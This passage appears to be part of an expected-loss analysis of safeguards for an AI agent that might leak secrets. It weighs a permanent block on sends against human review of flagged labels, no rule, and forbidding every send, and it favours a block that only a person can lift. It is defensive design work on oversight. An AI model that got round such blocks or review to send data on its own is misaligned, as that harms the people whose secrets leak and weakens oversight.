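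Review has the lowest expected loss here if the reviewer is careful. To beat the permanent block, the reviewer has to keep about 79% of the true labels. The last row uses the 13.6% from Anthropic's testers, which is pessimistic for someone who has the marked file open. But with a reviewer that careless, review would never have the lowest expected loss, however harmful a leak is. If nobody can do the reviews properly, the choice between a permanent block and no rule depends on the threshold of 6.2.

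Even a perfect reviewer allows 9 leaks, compared with 3 under the permanent block. The reviewer removes false labels, including some that happened to block sends in sessions where the labeler had missed a real secret. If a leak is more than 81 times as harmful as a wrongly denied send, the permanent block therefore does less total harm than review. Above 98 times, forbidding every send does even less harm, so the agent shouldn't send anything on its own.

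For most cases in between, the best policy is a block that stays in place unless a person finds that the label was false and lifts it. A better labeler makes this review much easier. At p = 0.1%, the reviewer would have about 190 labels to check instead of 1,089, and nearly half of them would mark real secrets.
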